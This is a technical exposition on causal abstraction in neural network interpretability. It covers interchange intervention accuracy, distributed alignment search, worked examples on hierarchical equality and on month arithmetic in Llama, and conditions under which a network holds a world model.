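The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. At most one of Y₁ and Y₂ is above zero, and their sum equals the gap between the inputs. Half the sum of the inputs plus half the gap gives the larger input.

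Marginalizing Y₃ leaves Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂). Merging Y₁ and Y₂ gives one variable Y whose value is a pair, here (0, 2). In the preprint, a value merge then reduces the pair to a bit meant to record whether X₁ ≥ X₂, and the high-level model outputs X₁ if the bit is 1 and X₂ if it is 0. The printed rule sets the bit to 1 when Y₁ ≥ 0, which is always true of a ReLU output. The rule should instead set it to 1 when Y₂ = 0, which is true exactly when X₁ ≥ X₂. With that correction, the high-level model agrees with the network on every pair of inputs.

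Geiger and colleagues call the result a constructive abstraction, but it fails under interventions on Y. If we run the network on the inputs 3 and 5 but set Y₁ and Y₂ to 1 and 0, their values on the inputs 2 and 1, the network outputs ½(1 + 0 + 3 + 5) = 4.5. The same intervention sets the high-level model's bit to 1, so that model outputs the first input, 3. The two outputs differ because the value merge combines (1, 0) and (2, 0) into one value, while the network's output depends on the size of the gap between the inputs as well as on which is larger.

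Merging the values differently fixes the example. Let the high-level variable be the gap D = Y₁ + Y₂, with the mechanism D = |X₁ − X₂|, and let the output be ½(D + X₁ + X₂). Pairs (Y₁, Y₂) with the same sum now have the same effect on the output, so the two models agree under every intervention on the inputs, the merged pair or the output. An algorithm that compares the numbers and picks the larger computes the same function as one that adds half the gap to half the sum, and its comparison bit can be read from the network without error. Only the intervention on Y shows that the network implements the second algorithm.

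### Concepts spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns each neuron to at most one high-level variable. Trained networks often do not divide this way, because a concept may correspond to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons, each of which also contributes to other concepts. Geiger and colleagues handle such cases by changing the coordinates of the space before assigning them to high-level variables.

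In their example, a network computes whether two binary inputs X₁ and X₂ are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. To two decimal places,

Y₁ = 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂ and Y₂ = 0.94X₂ − 0.34X₁.

The output neuron undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered inputs and checks whether the sum is 2. The hidden layer encodes both inputs exactly, but each of its two neurons holds a mix of them.

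Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that Y₁ stands for X₁ and tests this on the inputs 0 and 1, which give neuron values of 0.34 and 0.94. The researcher replaces Y₁ with 1.28, its value on the inputs 1 and 1. If the hypothesis were right, the network would now behave as though both inputs were 1. But the sum it recovers is about 2.2, so the output is 0. Putting both neurons into one group would avoid the mismatch, but then the high-level model could no longer set the hidden copy of one input without also setting the other.

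A bijective translation solves this by redescribing the same network in new variables. Here the reversible map τ rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees and leaves everything else unchanged. To find the mechanisms of the new variables, we translate their values back into activations, apply the old mechanisms and translate the result forward. The new hidden variables are copies of X₁ and X₂, and the output is 1 if they sum to 2. Each can now have its own group, and constructive abstraction applies as before. Changing the first new variable from 0 to 1 in the run above moves the neurons from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60), and the output correctly becomes 1.

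This intervention changes both neurons, but their new values still depend on the second input, so neither is fixed at a constant. Geiger and colleagues therefore use interventionals, which turn a model's old mechanisms into new ones. They work with families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions, in that changes to different variables can be made in any order and a later change to the same variable replaces an earlier one.

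Geiger and colleagues prove that every bijective translation is an exact transformation, so changing coordinates loses no causal information. The theorem holds for any bijection, however complicated, and if researchers may use any of them, the test of a high-level model becomes uninformative.

### Matching answers and matching mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. They distinguish a model's components, which for a causal model are its mechanisms, from the queries that one puts to it. A typical query asks how the outputs depend on the inputs when someone sets certain variables. An abstraction matches a high-level query Q with a low-level query q so that, for every low-level input x,

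τ(q(x)) = Q(τ(x)).

This is another commuting square. A family of translation maps that satisfies this equation for every matched pair of queries is a natural transformation. The homomorphism equation has the same form, with a single step of the dynamics as the query.

The restatement shows a difference between exact and constructive abstraction that the usual definitions obscure. An exact transformation maps concrete low-level interventions, such as "set these neurons to these numbers", to high-level ones, and it may map many neuron settings to the same high-level intervention. Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstraction is equivalent to a map in the other direction, from high-level queries to low-level ones. This map takes the query "what if someone set this variable?", with the value left open, to the same query about the variable's group of neurons. They regard this direction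 as more fundamental because it relates the two models' structures before anyone chooses values.

Two models can give matching answers to all these queries without having matching mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull introduce a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism has a counterpart in the low-level model. If the mechanism determines a variable X, its counterpart is a diagram of low-level mechanisms that leads from the groups for X's direct causes to the group for X. Translation must commute with this diagram as well as with the model's answers.

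A small network shows how the two relations can differ. It has inputs A and B and two neurons, N₁ = A + B and N₂ = B. The high-level model has the same inputs and one further variable X, which τ computes as N₁ − N₂ and whose mechanism is X = A. N₁ − N₂ equals A for every input, and if someone overwrites both neurons, X is set to their new difference. The network and the high-level model agree in all these cases, so this is a constructive abstraction. But X's mechanism uses only A, and no combination of the network's mechanisms computes N₁ and N₂ from A alone, because both need B. The influence of B disappears only when τ subtracts one neuron from the other. Setting N₂ to 0 and leaving N₁ alone would reveal it, since the difference would then be A + B. Constructive abstraction doesn't test this, because it covers only interventions on whole groups of neurons.

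Lorenz and Tull show that a constructive abstraction holds at the level of mechanisms if its partition meets certain further conditions. They leave it to later work to determine how often typical examples of abstraction meet these conditions.

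## Approximate abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, since a single intervention on which the two routes disagree refutes it. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers measure how closely the routes agree. Geiger and colleagues do this with an approximate transformation, which adds three ingredients to the maps τ and ω. A function Sim compares the results of the two routes and returns a number. A probability distribution P gives the chance of each intervention that ω translates. A statistic S, such as the mean, condenses all the comparisons into one number. With I drawn from P, the degree of approximation is

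S[Sim(τ(Solve(L under I)), Solve(H under ω(I)))].

In one of their examples, the low-level model adds any two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. Suppose that τ and ω round every number down to a multiple of 10. For 12 and 25, both routes give 30. For 17 and 25, adding first gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while rounding first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The routes differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the mean difference is 4.5. (The printed formula keeps the last digits and drops the tens, but the mean comes out the same.)

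An older definition instead uses the largest difference, which is 10 here. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call H a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if the two routes differ by at most α for every allowed intervention and all external conditions. When α is 0, this is the exact τ-abstraction described earlier. The user chooses how to measure the difference between two high-level states, because one researcher may care about errors that another can ignore.

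A worst-case bound guarantees a level of accuracy on every input, while a mean can hide failures on some of them. Suppose a network tracks a robot correctly on 63 of a grid's 64 squares and always fails on the last one. The network is right 98% of the time if all squares are equally likely, but it is always wrong if the robot stays on the last square. Geiger and colleagues accept that safety may require a perfectly faithful high-level model for some inputs, and they leave the choice of P and S open for such cases.

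The worst case can also be too strict. For example, a room can be set to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't intend this when they turn up a thermostat. Beckers and colleagues use this example to motivate a variant that assigns probabilities to the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. It averages over these ways and over external conditions, then takes the worst high-level intervention. Averaging is also useful for neural networks because, if Sim records only whether two answers match, one failure among thousands of interventions gives the same worst case as thousands of failures.

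### One interchange intervention in full

Computing any of these measures requires a set of interventions. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and copies activations from that run into the same network's run on another input, called the base. The researcher could instead set activations to arbitrary numbers, but most such settings would have no high-level meaning.

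Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, each a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The answer is true if the shapes match within both the first pair and the second pair, or within neither. In the high-level model, Y₁ is true if the first two shapes match, Y₂ is true if the last two match, and the output is true if Y₁ = Y₂.

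The network receives each shape as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand. If the first two shapes are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), units 1 to 4 of the first hidden layer compute

ReLU(a₁ − b₁), ReLU(a₂ − b₂), ReLU(b₁ − a₁), ReLU(b₂ − a₂).

These four numbers add up to D₁ = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero exactly when the shapes match. Units 5 to 8 do the same for the last two shapes, and their sum is D₂. The rest of the network computes the score

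|D₁ − D₂| − (1 − ε)(D₁ + D₂),

where ε is a small positive number. The score is positive if exactly one pair matches, zero if both match and negative if neither does. A positive score must therefore mean "false", and zero or less must mean "true". (The printed network attaches the score to the answer "true", which would reverse the answers.)

The alignment assigns units 1 to 4 to Y₁ and units 5 to 8 to Y₂. To test it, take pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square as the base and square, pentagon, triangle, triangle as the source. First, run the network on both inputs and record the hidden units. Then run it on the base again, but overwrite units 5 to 8 with their values from the source. With ε = 0.1, the three runs look like this:

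| Run | Units 1–4 | Units 5–8 | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | 0.162 | false |
| Source | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.158 | false |
| Base with units 5–8 from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | true |

Next, we make the matching swap in the high-level model. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false on the base, while Y₂ is true on the source, so we run the high-level model on the base with Y₂ set to true. It outputs "true". The network gave the same answer after its swap, so it passes this test, even though it answered "false" on both original inputs.

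The same two inputs also test Y₁. Overwriting units 1 to 4 of the base run with their source values gives a score of −2.84, so the network's answer is "true". After the same swap in the high-level model, Y₁ and Y₂ are both false, and the output is also "true". A companion tutorial, Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, performs this kind of swap on the high-level model, using letters for shapes. Its base is BBCD, and the first pair's value comes from ABCC.

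### From single swaps to an accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to earlier work on interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced. IIA is an approximate transformation in which Sim is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, S is the mean, and P is a distribution over swaps. Sim could instead compare the probabilities of the answers.

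Three shapes in four positions give 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one variable requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Swapping both, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. The handcrafted network agrees with the high-level model on all of them, so its IIA is 100%.

These counts overstate the evidence. Units 1 to 4 depend only on the first two shapes and are all zero whenever those shapes match, so they have only seven possible settings, one for all matching pairs and one for each of the six mismatched pairs. The same is true of units 5 to 8, so the half a million swaps produce just 49 distinct sets of hidden activations. Ordinary inputs produce all 49, so once this network answers the 81 inputs correctly, it cannot fail a swap. In a trained network, each hidden unit usually receives all four shapes. A swap can then create a combination of activations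 that no input produces, so accuracy on ordinary inputs no longer determines accuracy on swaps.

IIA also needs a baseline. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Swaps between different inputs can also be uninformative. If a network is always right and Y₁ is aligned with units that have no effect on its output, the swap never changes the network's answer, so it counts as a success whenever base and source have the same value of Y₁. If all shapes are equally likely, a pair matches with probability 1/3, so the values agree with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, which gives these useless units an IIA of about 56%. In their 2021 experiments on trained language networks, Geiger and colleagues avoided this inflation by focusing on swaps that change the output.

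IIA compares only outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the high-level model's variables and mechanisms affect the measure only through the model's answer after the swap. IIA does not check whether the network's internal state then continues to follow the high-level model's transitions.

Muratore and Mathis turned this into a method that needs no high-level algorithm. Suppose the correct option is second in a multiple-choice base question and fourth in the source question. If some activations encode the position of the correct option, swapping them should make the network choose the fourth option of the base question. To train on such swaps, a researcher must list the possible answers and state which one should follow a swap, but need not describe how the network finds the correct option. On a standard benchmark, the method did about as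 well as one trained on the answers of a complete algorithm. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence for a particular algorithm than it may seem, because any other algorithm that gives the same answers after the tested swaps would have the same IIA.

### Value maps that come from inputs

Constructive abstraction requires a map from each group's activations to the values of its high-level variable. For the swaps above, the researcher specifies only which units belong to which variable and how to translate inputs and outputs. Running both models on the same inputs determines the remaining maps. On the base input, units 5 to 8 hold 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123, and Y₂ is false, so the map sends these activations to "false". It sends four zeros to "true" because Y₂ is true on every input that produces them.

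This construction fails if two inputs produce the same activations in a group but different values of the high-level variable. Suppose someone mistakenly aligns Y₁ with units 5 to 8. These units hold four zeros both on pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where Y₁ is true, and on square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where Y₁ is false. No function can map the same activations to both values, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that the abstraction does not hold under such an alignment. One can still run the swaps. With all shapes equally likely, the network and the high-level model agree on 41 of every 81 swaps, or 51%, which is even less than for units that do nothing.

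The construction also yields a partial map, undefined for activations that no input produces. For example, no pair of shapes gives units 5 to 8 the values 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so no interchange intervention tests that setting.

The restriction to activations that some input produces applies to each group separately. Two groups may each hold values from real inputs even though no single input produces both, so the network would never produce the hidden layer as a whole without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* deals with this problem. The handcrafted network avoids it only because its two groups depend on different shapes.

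### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which variable, and there may be no such units. Earlier researchers tried many groups of units and kept the one with the highest IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of coordinates. This can help in cases like the earlier network with two rotated inputs, where no single neuron represented either input but rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees separated them.

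DAS multiplies a layer's activations h by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing any lengths or angles, and its transpose reverses the operation. The researcher reserves k of the new coordinates for a high-level variable. If Q consists of the k rows of R that compute these coordinates, the swap is

h_new = h_base + Qᵀ(Q h_source − Q h_base).

Q h_base and Q h_source are the values of the k coordinates on the base and source inputs. The formula replaces the base values with the source values, leaves all other coordinates unchanged, and converts the result back to the original units. The network then continues its run from h_new.

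The matrix R starts out arbitrary, and gradient descent improves it while the network's weights stay fixed. For each training swap, the high-level model determines the correct answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer after the swap. IIA itself would not work as a loss because it changes only when an answer flips, so it gives gradient descent no direction between flips. Interchange intervention training instead fixes the alignment and trains the network to fit the high-level model.

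Gradient descent does not set k, the number of coordinates swapped. If k is too small, part of the variable keeps its value from the base run. If it is too large, the swap may also copy other information from the source. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate size and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns the size with Boundless DAS, which gives the new coordinates adjustable weights that determine how much of each value comes from the source.

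Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 88% with one dimension for each of Y₁ and Y₂, 97% with two and 100% with eight. A brute-force search through groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. In the second layer, DAS never exceeded 67%, even in larger networks, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons. DAS also rejected a rival high-level model, which solves the task by storing the identity of the first object and computing everything else in the last step. The IIA for this model stayed near 50%.

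These figures favour DAS because they were computed on the same swaps used to train its rotation. A flexible enough search can fit chance patterns in its training swaps, and with a very wide hidden layer it can raise IIA even in a network with random weights. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore scores the finished rotation on held-out swaps. This guards against overfitting to particular pairs of inputs, but it cannot show that the high-level model has the right variables.

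A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows how the variables can be wrong despite a perfect IIA. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi", because every taxi is a car. The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 100%. They then applied a second rotation within that subspace and found the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace seems to store the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test would succeed in either case. For hierarchical equality, the same check on the subspace for Y₁ found no trace of the first object's identity (an IIA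 of 51%), which is much better evidence that the network had computed the comparison by that point.

### Months and weekdays in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to a larger model, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, to learn how it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Their simplest high-level model has an input (August), an offset (six) and an output (February). Swapping the input from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer "December", which is two months after October. They also tested weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition.

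For each task they sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts, trained DAS on 3,584 of them and tested it on the other 512. The activations came from the last position of the prompt, just before Llama produces its answer. In layer 18, the best subspaces had these test IIAs:

| Task | Input | Offset | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
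| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the layer. The input and offset figures come from just before the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and the output figures come from just after it. After this block, the IIA for the input month drops by about 80 percentage points. Feucht and colleagues infer that the block combines input and offset into a result. The drop supports this inference because swapping the input can no longer work properly once the network has used it to compute the answer.

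The lower figures for addition still show that the interventions have substantial control over the answer. A sum of two numbers up to 100 has 199 possible values, so guessing would rarely succeed, whereas 60% on hierarchical equality is barely better than chance. The figures are somewhat flattering, however, because Feucht and colleagues sampled only from prompts that Llama answers correctly, and it answered just 65.3% of the month questions correctly. They also chose the subspace size that did best on the test pairs, so those pairs were not entirely held out.

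The IIA for the output month doesn't show whether the subspace holds the month, February, or the sum 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers turn into a month. Both hypotheses predict the same answers after every swap within the months task, so Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from month questions into addition prompts. With "six months after August" as the source, a stored sum should make Llama answer 14. In over 60% of these swaps, Llama gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Sources whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to March.

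Llama therefore appears to do ordinary addition first and then convert the sum to a month. The high-level variable "output month" merges sums that the network keeps separate. Consistent with this, 63% of swaps from questions that Llama had answered wrongly still produced the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for instance, Llama could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

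## When an abstraction test establishes the control-theoretic condition

The interchange interventions on Llama swapped quantities within a single calculation, but testing for a world model in the stronger sense requires a high-level model with steps. None of the works cited so far derives the homomorphism equation from constructive abstraction, so the full derivation follows.

### Unrolling both systems

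Suppose a recurrent network with state x and rule f receives the same actions as an environment with state s and rule F. Unrolling both in time, as described earlier, gives a low-level model of the network with states x₀, x₁, … and a high-level model of the environment with states s₀, s₁, …. The alignment assigns the whole network state at each step to the environment state at that step, using the same map h every time, and leaves the actions unchanged.

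Suppose the environment is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment. Let a be any action and x any network state where h is defined.

1. Set x₀ to x and the first action to a, and run the network. Its next state is f(x, a), which h translates into h(f(x, a)).
2. Now translate the intervention first. It sets s₀ to h(x) and the first action to a. Running the environment gives s₁ = F(h(x), a).
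3. Constructive abstraction requires the two routes to agree on every high-level variable, including s₁. Therefore h(f(x, a)) = F(h(x), a).

Conversely, if the equation holds for every state and action, the network and environment still match after any set of interventions on states and actions, because each intervention puts them in matching states and each later step preserves the match. Constructive abstraction also requires h to reach every environment state, and when it does, the environment is a model of the network in the sense of Baltieri and colleagues. The two commuting diagrams therefore express the same condition for a recurrent network with a shared h.

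If h is defined only on some set U of activations, the equation also requires the network to stay in U. States that h merges must also stay merged, as the two counters showed. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) proves that when they do, exactly one rule for the merged states fits the system. So once researchers have fixed h, the network determines the transitions, and the test is whether they match the environment's. The proposition covers only a single step, however, because a state in U may have a successor outside U.

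The derivation also depends on aligning the whole state. Lorenz and Tull show that, in deterministic models, a constructive abstraction holds at the level of mechanisms if every path by which one group of neurons can influence another passes through at least one of the groups for the second group's direct causes. When each group contains the whole state, every path from the past to x₂ runs through x₁ or the latest action, so the condition holds. If h reads only half of the units, x₀ can influence the aligned half of x₂ through the other half of x₁. An intervention on the aligned units leaves the other units at their values from the run, so the equation is tested only for those values.

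### One map for every step

Constructive abstraction allows a different map for each high-level variable. If the maps may differ between steps, the derivation gives only

hₜ₊₁(f(x, a)) = F(hₜ(x), a),

and a network that does nothing can satisfy this. Let the environment be a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, without any actions. Let the network have four states and never leave the one it starts in. If hₜ(x) is the remainder of x + t on division by 4, every square commutes under every intervention. The maps do all the counting.

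The separate maps amount to one map on pairs (x, t), so the test shows only that the network together with a step counter tracks the environment. This is harmless if the network contains the counter, but here the researcher supplies it, so the dynamics come from the researcher. Separate maps also give no predictions beyond the last step for which a map was fitted.

Actions make this trick harder. If the counter adds 0 or 1 depending on the action, the frozen network fails, because hₜ₊₁(x) would have to equal both hₜ(x) and hₜ(x) + 1. But a network that only stores its past actions still passes with a single map, because the map can compute the count from the stored actions. Excluding that network requires a limit on the complexity of h.

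### The direction of the map

The map in the derivation runs in the opposite direction to the map in Hepburn and Wonham's control theorem. A clock illustrates what this difference means for an abstraction test.

The clock has twelve states, 0 to 11, and advances by one every tick. It produces a disturbance that depends only on the remainder when its state is divided by 4, so the disturbance repeats every four ticks. A controller with four states, 0 to 3, can cancel the disturbance by advancing in step with the clock. The map from each clock state to its remainder commutes with the ticking, even when the clock goes from 11 to 0 and the controller from 3 to 0, so the controller is an image of the clock.

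No function h from the controller's four states can reach all twelve clock states. Allowing h to miss some clock states doesn't help, because the controller returns to its starting state after four ticks. h must then give the same clock state as before, but the clock has moved on by four. An abstraction test with the full clock as its high-level model would therefore reject a controller that does its job perfectly.

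Sometimes no map commutes in either direction. Suppose the controller counts to eight instead, and uses only the remainder on division by 4. The same argument as before rules out both directions, because eight ticks return the controller to its starting state but not the clock, and twelve ticks return the clock but not the controller. Both systems still map onto a four-state counter.

The repair is to look for a shared simpler model M, with its own rule G, and for two maps onto it, h from the network and φ from the world:

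h(f(x, a)) = G(h(x), a) and φ(F(s, a)) = G(φ(s), a).

When M is the controller, h is the identity and φ is the map of the control theorem. When M is the environment, φ is the identity and h is the map derived from constructive abstraction.

The two equations are not sufficient. A model with a single state satisfies them for any network and any world, so M must distinguish the states that matter, which for the controller are the four phases of the disturbance. The network and the world must also agree at some point, with h(x) = φ(s), because a controller that starts one tick late satisfies both equations but always applies the wrong correction. Once they agree, the equations keep them in agreement as long as both receive the same actions.

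The definition by Li and colleagues has this form, with M as their simplified description of the world and h(x) = φ(s) as the required agreement. Because they leave out actions, their diagram has no counterpart of G, so it does not distinguish a network that updates its state from one that reconstructs it from scratch at every step. They call a joint account of states, actions and the results of actions an important extension, and the two equations above are one way to provide it.

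Their other conditions are still useful when the model includes actions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the network's input. Their example is a network that predicts successive measurements of a system with n dimensions. Takens's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 consecutive measurements contains a distorted copy of the system's full state. Sliding the window forward by one measurement moves that copy as the system moves. The window therefore satisfies the homomorphism equation before any network has processed it, so finding the same structure in the activations would not be evidence that the network computed it.

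They also call M "causally complete" if it determines the network's whole output. They expect this to be rare outside synthetic tasks, so they define a weaker condition, in which M determines some aspect of the output. For example, one neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing its value made the generated reviews positive or negative, but generally didn't determine the next character.

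### From outputs back to states

Because IIA compares only outputs, it can be perfect even when the homomorphism equation fails. Suppose the high-level model is a counter modulo 4 that outputs "even" or "odd", and the network alternates between two states. After any swap, and at every later tick, the network and the counter produce the same output. IIA is therefore 100%, but no function maps the network's two states onto all four counter states.

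The next states can also be wrong when the network has enough states. Suppose a network stores a robot's position twice. It uses the first copy for its current answer and the second to compute both copies of the next position. Swapping the first copy always produces the right current answer, but the second copy is unchanged, so the network returns to the base run one step later.

These examples suggest what a stronger test needs: it should swap whole states, follow the outputs through later actions, and use an environment whose states eventually show a difference. Under these conditions agreement on outputs does force agreement on next states. The proof is not taken from the cited works, though it resembles a standard argument in automata theory. Assume the following:

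- Researchers can put the network into any state in a set U by replacing its whole state. The network never leaves U, and h gives an environment state for each member of U.
- From every x in U, and for every finite sequence of actions, the network's outputs match those of the environment started at h(x).
- For any two different environment states, some finite sequence of actions, possibly empty, leads to different outputs.

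Take any x in U and any action a. We want to show that h(f(x, a)), the environment state read from the network after the action, equals F(h(x), a), the correct next state. Let w be any further sequence of actions. The network's outputs from f(x, a) under w match the environment's outputs from h(f(x, a)) under w. They are also the outputs the network gives under w after starting from x and receiving a, so they match the environment's outputs from F(h(x), a) under w. No sequence w separates these two environment states, so by the third assumption they are the same.

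Researchers can test a collection of action sequences that separates every pair of environment states instead of testing every sequence, provided they run each one both alone and after each single action. On an empty grid eight columns wide, for example, a robot facing east in column 3 and one in column 4 both have a clear way ahead until each has moved forward four times, when only the second is blocked. In an environment with n states, sequences of fewer than n actions separate every pair that can be separated.

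We can merge environment states that never differ in output. The proof then gives the equation for the merged environment, a shared model M. In the even-or-odd example, M has two states. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats state abstractions of this kind as homomorphisms that preserve a system's dynamics and leave its inputs and outputs unchanged. It distinguishes them from homomorphisms of Markov decision processes, which can also translate actions. Wonham's detectability condition has a similar role in control theory, although there the controller's state must eventually differ.

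This solves only part of the problem, because swapping a recurrent network's whole state keeps nothing from the base run except its later actions. The result is the source run continued with those actions. If U contains only states from ordinary runs, the second assumption therefore amounts to correct predictions on every ordinary run, and the interventions add nothing. They add something when they swap only part of a state and so create a mixture that no ordinary run contains. But researchers then need an explicit h for these mixtures and their successors, whereas the usual test obtains its value maps from ordinary inputs.

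A perfect predictor can also pass without having what most people would call a world model. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Like the network that stores its past actions, this program satisfies the homomorphism equation if h is allowed to compute the board from the moves.

### Checking every step

Researchers can compare intermediate states directly instead of through their effect on outputs. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and his co-authors compare this approach with two tests based on outputs. In what they call a locally consistent abstraction, each high-level variable has an explicit map from its low-level counterpart. For each variable, applying the network's mechanism and then mapping the result must give the same value as mapping the values of the variable's direct causes and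 then applying the high-level mechanism. For the unrolled network, this requirement is the homomorphism equation.

They note that if the local condition holds exactly for all possible inputs, the network is also globally consistent with the high-level model, as the converse above suggests. Local and global tests can disagree when agreement is only approximate or when the activations come only from ordinary inputs. The comparison includes IIA and causal scrubbing, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that would leave every value in the high-level model unchanged, and checks whether the network's average output stays the same.

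If a network's output is constant, both output-based tests accept any high-level model with the same constant output, whatever its internal mechanism. The local test rejects a mechanism that has no counterpart in the network. If a network instead runs two copies of the same circuit and averages their results, the local test will often accept a high-level model that includes only one copy, because every step in it is correct. The other tests reject this model because changing one copy does not have the full effect that the model predicts.

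Causal scrubbing accepts an explanation for every network if each variable in the high-level model just stores the values of all its causes. Any swap that changes an activation then also changes the high-level model, so causal scrubbing permits no such swap. The other two methods reject this explanation. The local test can accept the claim that a variable is constant when it is constant only on ordinary inputs, because the test does not carry unusual combinations of activations forward through several steps.

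For world models, the duplicate circuits matter most. A local test can establish that the network contains a state that follows the environment's transitions, even if the network's answer depends only partly on that state. IIA can establish that the answer depends on some activations, even if those activations do not update correctly. According to the post, full causal abstraction rules out both failures. It is also hard to check, because the explicit maps can be hard to find. In the worst case, finding one would amount to inverting a function designed to be practically impossible to invert.

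### How errors grow over several steps

One of the post's examples simulates a double pendulum, which is chaotic. The low-level model uses 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. At each step the two differ only by a rounding error, so the total error in the local test is small. If the simulation runs long enough, the final positions are unrelated, and the high-level model is completely wrong as measured by IIA.

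A standard bound explains the difference. Suppose that h(f(x, a)) and F(h(x), a) are never more than e apart, and that one step of F multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, its Lipschitz constant. Start the environment at h(x₀) and give both systems the same actions. If the decoded network state and the environment state are d apart, then after another step they are at most e + Ld apart: e for the new error, and Ld for what the environment's dynamics do to the old one. Since d starts at 0, the error after k steps is at most

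e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With e = 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is just under 0.02 if L = 0.5, 0.2 if L = 1, and about 1.87 if L = 1.2. An environment whose states converge, like a room with a thermostat, damps small errors, while a chaotic one amplifies them. The bound also assumes that e holds at every state the network visits, including those it reaches because of earlier errors. A one-step test on ordinary activations does not establish this.

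Distances mean little when states are discrete, such as street corners, so researchers usually report accuracy. If a network makes the correct transition 95% of the time, its failures are independent, and it never recovers from one, it completes 20 steps correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Independence is a strong assumption. If all the failures happened in the same 5% of runs, the network would complete 95% of runs correctly. If each run failed at exactly one of its 20 steps, it would complete none. Single-step accuracy is 95% in all three cases, so only tests over several steps can distinguish them.

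### Transformers without a single updated state

The derivation assumed a state that the network overwrites at every step, which a transformer may not have. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why. Within a transformer, information flows from earlier to later items in the sequence and from lower to higher layers, but never from higher to lower layers. If the network computes the state after each action from the state before it, each new state must appear in a higher layer than the previous one, so the network runs out of layers after enough actions.

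*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes how a network could simulate its environment one action at a time. The state after the t-th action would appear at position t in layer t. In earlier layers, position t would hold only the t-th action. The top edge of the commuting square would then run diagonally, from each position and layer to the next position and layer. Each layer has its own weights, so there is no single f, and researchers have to justify using one h for all the layers.

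The state's move into deeper layers also limits how the network can use it. Mozer and colleagues discuss a language model that was given a passage about a man with a fishing pole who drives to "the bank". Activations deep in the network represented a riverbank. The lower layers at later words could not access that interpretation, and the model's output stated that an ATM was likely there.

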